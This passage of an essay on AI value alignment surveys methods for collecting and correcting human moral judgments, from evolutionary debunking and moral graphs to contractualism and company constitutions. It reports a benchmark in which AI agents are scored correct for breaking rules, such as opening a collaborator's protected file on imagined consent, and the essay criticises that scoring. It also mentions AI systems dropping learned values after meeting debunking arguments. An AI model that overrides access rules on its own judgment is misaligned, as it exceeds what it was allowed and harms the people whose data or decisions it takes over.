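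Selecting for confidence can also distort the data. Suppose 100 people judge an act. Thirty are sure it is wrong, ten are sure it is fine, and sixty lean towards "fine" without much confidence. Then 70% of all the verdicts are "fine", but 75% of the confident ones are "wrong". Keeping only the confident verdicts would reverse the majority by removing people who may have noticed that the question is hard.

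### What a filter takes for granted

Critics call the method circular because a developer must already have a view about which influences distort moral judgments before removing the distortions. Cecchini and colleagues accept that their filters assume some norms. For example, they try to reduce prejudice because they assume that human dignity should be respected. They reply that nobody can collect moral judgments from a neutral position, since even choosing which facts to include in a case involves values. They think developers should rely openly on norms that liberal democracies and scientists already accept rather than bring in arbitrary ones unnoticed.

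This reply works well for race, which most participants in the kidney survey had already rejected as a basis for priority, but not for physical force, because people disagree about whether force matters. A developer who thinks it doesn't could treat people's horror at the push as a bias and reword the footbridge case until the horror fades. The resulting data would then seem to confirm the view he started with.

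So filtering can weaken the second premise, but only where someone has already solved the problem in the third. It is easy and useful when people agree about what counts as a distortion, but when they disagree, it gives the filter's designer a lot of power over the result. Publishing the filter at least gives other people something specific to criticize.

### An influence that every rater shares

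Comparing raters can reveal only influences that affect some of them more than others, so it could miss the influence of evolution, which may have shaped everyone's moral judgments in much the same way.

In *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, Dale and Saad (2024) examine what evolutionary debunking arguments mean for AI. They adapt a thought experiment in which you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, then discover that someone slipped you a pill designed to produce that belief. The belief might still be true, but you have lost your justification for holding it. In evolutionary debunking arguments, natural selection plays the role of the pill, because it favoured moral beliefs that helped our ancestors survive and reproduce, whether or not those beliefs were true.

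Some philosophers use this argument against all moral beliefs, and others against particular ones. Greene has used it against the view that some acts are wrong even when they do more good than harm, and François Jaquet has used it against the belief that humans matter more than other animals. Such arguments are very controversial, partly because they might discredit many non-moral beliefs too. Dale and Saad point out, without claiming that the arguments succeed, that even an unsuccessful one can lower someone's confidence in a moral view.

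The evolutionary origins of moral judgments pose the greatest threat for people who believe in moral truths that don't depend on what anyone thinks. The threat is smaller if the goal is to learn what people would stand by after informed reflection, because a judgment's origin then matters only if learning about it would change someone's mind. A father who learns that natural selection explains his love for his children will presumably go on loving them and be glad that he does, but he may feel differently about his distrust of foreigners. Dale and Saad make a similar point about someone who believes that wasting food is always wrong. If she would drop this belief if she learned where it came from, its origin counts against it even if morality depends on our attitudes.

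These arguments also raise a practical problem because an AI system might first encounter them after training. If it can follow them, it might abandon values it had learned correctly. Its developers could train it on good human responses to such arguments, but experts disagree about which responses are good. Public ratings wouldn't help much either, since few people have thought about the question.

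Dale and Saad recommend that systems err on the side of changing their values too little, because a mistaken change could make a safe and powerful system dangerous, while a correct change wouldn't make a dangerous system safe. They suggest training systems to ask a human before any high-stakes action, or giving power only to a "parliament" of AI models with different moral outlooks. They propose testing such a parliament by giving it fabricated evidence that we believe early death is bad only because of an evolutionary accident, then having it vote on whether to kill someone for a slightly larger budget. The parliament passes if at least one member votes no. A body that needs broad agreement will often do nothing, and they admit that this is a poor policy in some situations, such as driving on a motorway.

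### Does thinking longer change the verdict?

A developer could ask people to think before they answer, instead of discarding hasty verdicts. This would also undermine the second premise if thinking weakens the influences people don't value.

Paxton, Ungar and Greene (2012) reported two experiments that seemed encouraging. The first was the one with trick questions, whose result others have failed to replicate. In the second, 142 people read about consenting adult siblings who have sex, along with either a strong or a weak argument that this is acceptable. Some had time to think before judging and some didn't. The quality of the argument mattered more for those who had time. This is a better test than counting changed verdicts, because if reflection improves judgment, it should make good arguments more persuasive relative to bad ones.

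*Two Preregistered Replications* (2022) repeated this second experiment with 347 and then 717 Czech students, who had either no time or two minutes to think about the argument. In the first replication, neither the argument's quality nor the time made any difference. In the second, the strong argument had a very small effect, which was no larger for students who had time to think.

Reflection has been no more effective on philosophical questions outside ethics, such as whether someone in a story knows something or only believes it. In *On Second Thought*, Kneer, Colaço and colleagues (2021) tried to make people reflect by delaying their answers, paying them, asking them to justify their answers, or priming them to think analytically. None of this changed their verdicts. Kneer and colleagues define reflection as attention and mental effort, but some philosophers reply that proper reflection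 needs a conversation in which someone varies the example and draws out its implications. That may be right, but a company could hardly hold such a conversation for each of a million labels.

The best evidence that reflection changes moral verdicts comes from the three experiments mentioned earlier, in which people thought about their reasons or relied on intuition. Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, gave each participant 48 dilemmas and analysed the answers with a model that has three parameters. With probability $C$, a person decides by the consequences. If she doesn't, then with probability $N$ she follows the relevant moral norm. If she does neither, she chooses inaction with probability $I$. When an act would break a norm but do more good than harm, the probability that she accepts it is

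$$C + (1-C)(1-N)(1-I)$$

With $C = 0.2$, $N = 0.3$ and $I = 0.5$, this comes to 48%. If $N$ rises to 0.5, it falls to 40%. When a norm requires an act, such as helping someone in need, and the act does more good than harm, the same rise in $N$ makes her more likely to accept it (80%, up from 72%). The researchers can estimate the three numbers separately because the dilemmas vary both in whether the norm forbids or requires action and in the balance of costs and benefits.

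Thinking about reasons raised $N$ in all three experiments. In the third, $N$ didn't rise among people who thought about their intuitions instead, so thinking about the dilemma doesn't explain the effect by itself. PsyPost reports that the time people took doesn't explain it either. The effects on the other two numbers were inconsistent. Thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to consequences in only one experiment, and it made them favour action in the first experiment and inaction in the second.

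### Is a changed verdict a better one?

People disagree about whether following norms more closely is an improvement. Someone who thinks only consequences matter could say the participants talked themselves into rules they had learned as children, while someone who thinks rules matter could say they remembered something important. People may also favor norms when they look for reasons because "don't lie" is easier to put into words than a balance of costs and benefits. The researchers didn't control which reasons people thought about, so the results can't settle this.

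A developer therefore needs some other sign that a new verdict is an improvement. It is more likely to be one if it lasts, if good arguments produce it more readily than bad ones, and if the person still accepts it after learning what prompted the change. The norm experiments compared groups given different instructions, so they show that thinking about reasons changes verdicts, but not that anyone would prefer the new verdicts to the old ones. The study of Czech students tested whether reflection makes good arguments more persuasive and found no evidence that it does.

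Discussion may produce better moral judgments than solitary thought. Cecchini and colleagues cite evidence that people judge other people's arguments more accurately than their own. But raters who talk to each other also influence each other through things other than arguments, such as friendship, and their verdicts are no longer independent.

Reflection also takes time. The 289 people in the kidney survey gave 8,092 verdicts and spent about 34 hours in total on the survey. Two minutes of thought per verdict would have taken about 270 hours. It seems more sensible to reserve reflection for cases on which people disagree with each other or contradict themselves.

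### Collecting reasons along with verdicts

Collecting reasons attacks the third premise, because a person's reasons may show which features of a case she cares about and which merely influenced her. In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman describe a way of doing this called moral graph elicitation. It works roughly like this:

1. A participant reads a difficult question that someone might ask a chatbot. In one example, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks what she should do. The participant says how the chatbot should respond.
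2. A language model interviews her about her answer. It tries to get past slogans to what she thinks deserves attention in such a situation, and writes this up as a "values card" that she can correct.
3. Participants then see pairs of cards, each with a short story about someone who used to follow one value in that situation and now follows the other. They say whether this person has become wiser.
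4. If enough participants agree that she has, the software draws an arrow from the old value to the new one. The resulting network is the moral graph, and the values that the arrows tend to lead to come out on top for that kind of situation.

Klingefjord and colleagues tried this with a representative sample of 500 Americans and three divisive questions. About 89% of participants felt the process represented them well, and a similar share thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value wasn't voted the wisest. On abortion, values from women who had sought advice about it themselves often ranked at the top, although nobody had designated these women as experts.

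These are good results for a method that people must accept before anyone can use it, but a fair process can still get people's values wrong. The graph also depends on a new kind of verdict, about whether a change of values makes someone wiser. This is a sensible question because it is close to asking what people would stand by on reflection. But a language model writes the stories, and its wording could influence the answers just as a loaded description of a trolley case would. Participants might also approve a card that doesn't quite express what they think. The choice blindness experiments suggest that a participant's approval of a well-written card is weak evidence that the card is accurate.

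### The right verdict for the wrong reason

The case for collecting reasons is even stronger for finding out what a machine has learned. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar (2026) surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that evaluated the moral competence of language models. All but one looked at the models' verdicts, and 52 compared models with a standard of correctness, such as the answers of online workers or experts. Snoswell and colleagues argue that matching these answers doesn't show moral competence.

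One objection to these tests is that researchers have already picked out the morally relevant facts, so each question is a short story containing little else. A real hospital file might mention a patient's dependent mother in one sentence on page 60, and a system that missed it could still have scored perfectly on the test. Only one of the 69 papers required models to find the relevant details in unfiltered information, and only three tested whether a model could tell when it needed to know more.

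They also object to treating the majority's answer as correct. Reasonable people disagree about most hard moral questions, and combining their answers can produce a position that makes no sense. Suppose three raters answer three questions about a heavy drinker who needs a kidney.

| | Did he know the risk? | Should people who knowingly ruin their health wait longer? | Should he wait longer? |
|---|---|---|---|
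| First rater | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second rater | Yes | No | No |
| Third rater | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each rater is consistent, but a model that matched the majority on every question would give contradictory answers: that he knew the risk, that people who know the risk should wait longer, and that he shouldn't wait longer.

Snoswell and colleagues would judge a model by whether its verdicts fall within a reasonable range, whether it can justify them, whether it treats similar cases alike, and whether its mistakes are reasonable. They also want researchers to collect examples of good moral reasoning, so that developers can train one system to recognize it and then use that system to train others. This would make reasons the main training data. People would still have to judge which reasoning is good, and experts in ethics disagree about that too.

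Comparing a model's verdicts with human ones still has some use as a test. A model that approves of obvious cruelty has failed, whatever reasons it gives. But passing on easy cases is not evidence of how the model will handle hard ones.

### If people invent their reasons

One objection is that people often make up reasons after the fact. Suppose Maya says that the heavy drinker should wait because he would probably damage the new kidney as well. If her real reason is that she dislikes heavy drinkers, a machine that learns from her explanation will learn the wrong reason for her verdict.

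The objection is strong if we want to know what caused the verdict. It is weaker if we want to know what Maya values, because she may sincerely endorse a reason that she thought of only a moment ago. The test is whether she will use that reason to decide other cases. Snoswell and colleagues apply the same test to machines, arguing that a justification is valuable only if it expresses something the system would treat as equally binding in similar situations. None of the 69 papers checked whether the reasons that models gave had produced their verdicts.

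A developer can check Maya's reason by using it to predict her answers. If she cares about the future of the kidney, she should stop objecting to a drinker who gave up ten years ago, and she should start objecting to a teetotaller who refuses to take his medication. Suppose that people who really hold this reason give the predicted answer 90% of the time, and people who invented it do so 50% of the time. If the developer starts with even odds and Maya gives three predicted answers in a row, the probability that she holds the reason becomes

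$$\frac{0.9^3}{0.9^3 + 0.5^3} \approx 0.85$$

Maya might give consistent answers only because she has committed herself to a reason and doesn't want to look foolish. To check for this, the developer could present some of the new cases before asking for her reason and others weeks afterward. This method needs several answers where a learner that took Maya at her word would need one, but the extra answers also show how widely her reason applies, which a verdict alone doesn't.

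### Values that people would have

Other researchers accept much of the sceptical argument and conclude that machines should aim at something other than what people currently say. The oldest version of this idea aims at idealized values. Muehlhauser and Helm introduce it with the example of Mary, who wants to eat cake but wishes she didn't want to. A machine that serves the desires she wishes she had will not give her cake.

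Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, extended this idea to everyone in 2004 under the name coherent extrapolated volition. He proposed that a powerful AI system work out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and "had grown up farther together", and then act on the wishes that agree. Muehlhauser and Helm hope that better information would bring people's desires closer. If one man wants to worship Jesus and another wants to worship Allah, and both learn that neither exists, their desires may converge to some degree. They also like that this target leaves room for moral progress, while building today's values into a machine would not.

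They admit that nobody knows how to carry out the extrapolation, whose values should go into it, or how far the results would converge. Two people could learn the same facts in a different order and end up with different values. They suggest starting with the brain's goal-directed system, whose judgments may be more consistent than people's choices, rather than the system that stores habits, which they call "blind" and "stupid". But favoring the goal-directed system is another normative assumption. If scientists consulted only that system, they would miss part of what matters to the man who learned honesty as a habit and now values it for its own sake.

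This process still depends on human judgments at the start and the end. Someone first has to judge which changes to a person count as improvements and which would merely turn her into somebody else. Then, when the machine predicts what people would want if they were idealized, only people who haven't been idealized can check the prediction. If it horrifies them, they can't tell whether it is wrong or whether they would agree with it after being idealized.

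### Agreements that people would accept

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan Zhi-Xuan, Micah Carroll, Matija Franklin and Hal Ashton propose a more modest target. They argue that AI systems should follow standards appropriate to their social role, such as general-purpose assistant, and that the people affected should negotiate those standards. We already treat human professionals this way. Patients expect a doctor to meet standards that both patients and doctors can accept, but not to share all their values. A machine could follow a rule against taking blood from unwilling people without a complete theory of what Tess values.

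Levine, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Resource Rational Contractualism Should Guide AI Alignment*, turn the bargaining account of moral psychology into a goal for AI. The ideal is whatever the affected people would agree to if they could all negotiate with full information. Since they usually can't, the system picks the method $m$ that offers the best trade-off between the quality of the agreement and the cost of reaching it:

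$$\max_m \; E\left[\prod_i \Delta u_i(x_m) - C(m, x_m)\right]$$

Here $x_m$ is the arrangement that method $m$ arrives at, $\Delta u_i$ is what person $i$ gains from it, and $C$ is the cost of using the method. Suppose following a rule costs almost nothing and gives two people a gain of 2 each, for a product of 4. Simulating a negotiation costs 2 but finds an arrangement in which each gains 3. The product is then 9, or 7 after subtracting the cost, so the simulation is better than the rule. If the rule also gave them 3 each, following it would be better, because the simulation would add cost without increasing anyone's gain.

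Levine and colleagues tested four language models on 240 stories in which an AI agent could break a rule. In one, the agent has to decide whether to open a research collaborator's protected file when it can't reach her to ask. In the 120 easy stories, breaking the rule does real harm and benefits only the rule-breaker. In the 120 hard ones, it does little harm and benefits everyone.

| Instruction to the model | Easy stories | Hard stories | Amount of text produced |
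|---|---|---|---|
| Follow simple rules | Nearly perfect | Low accuracy | Small |
| Simulate a negotiation | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Largest |
| Choose between the two methods | Nearly perfect | Between the other two | In between |

The instruction to choose a method helped the smallest model most. A fourth instruction was to answer yes or no without explaining. This took little compute, and the answers were reasonably accurate, though less so on the hard stories.

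These results are weak evidence of whether people would accept the machines' decisions. The researchers set the correct answers themselves and defined "correct" as whatever benefits everyone, so the right answer in every hard story was to break the rule. A model that simulates a negotiation aimed at mutual benefit should do well on such a test almost by definition. Nobody asked a real collaborator whether she minded an AI system opening her protected file because it had imagined her consent, and some people would mind a great deal even if the system guessed correctly.

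The approach also needs human judgments. A system can't simulate a negotiation without knowing what each party wants, and it has to learn that from what they say and do, so it again has to separate values from errors. Someone must also decide when an agreement is fair. The negotiation prompt told models to ignore prior assumptions about rights, but most people would want a worker with no other options to keep some rights, whatever he would agree to. Levine and colleagues do exclude agreements that rest on deception, manipulation or coercion, though people disagree about where coercion begins. They even include ordinary training on verdicts, which they describe as a low-effort way to reuse past agreements by looking for the most similar case.

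### What the laboratories write down

AI companies now combine written principles with ratings. Levine and colleagues describe one such method, Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model criticizes and revises its own answers using a list of written principles, then trains on the revised versions. An AI system then judges further answers against the same principles, and its judgments train a reward model. This greatly reduces the need for human labels. OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment trains models to reason about written policies before they answer.

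The constitution Anthropic published for its model, Claude, in January 2026 relies more on explaining values than on listing rules, although it includes a few absolute prohibitions. Anthropic wants Claude to treat moral questions as humbly as open scientific ones, and to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. This is close to Rawls's method, except that the model does some of the adjusting. Anthropic also uses Claude to write training examples and to rank answers by how well they fit the constitution. Many of the judgments that shape a new model therefore come from an earlier model that learned morality from human writing.

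OpenAI's Model Spec is like a legal code in that it ranks instructions by who gave them. OpenAI's own rules come first, followed by those of the businesses that build on its models, and then the user's. When OpenAI first published the Model Spec in 2024, it said the document would guide the people who write and rate training examples. Written principles can reduce some random error in these ratings, because raters who would otherwise interpret "helpful" differently can look up what the company means by it. But a wrong principle can add systematic error, because every rater will apply it.

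To find such mistakes, the companies have to look at particular cases and ask whether the answers seem right. In 2025, OpenAI asked about a thousand people around the world to rank possible answers to difficult questions, compared their rankings with the Model Spec, and changed some of the rules where the two disagreed. The rankings were also verdicts, and OpenAI still had to decide whether each disagreement showed a fault in its rules or in the rankings.
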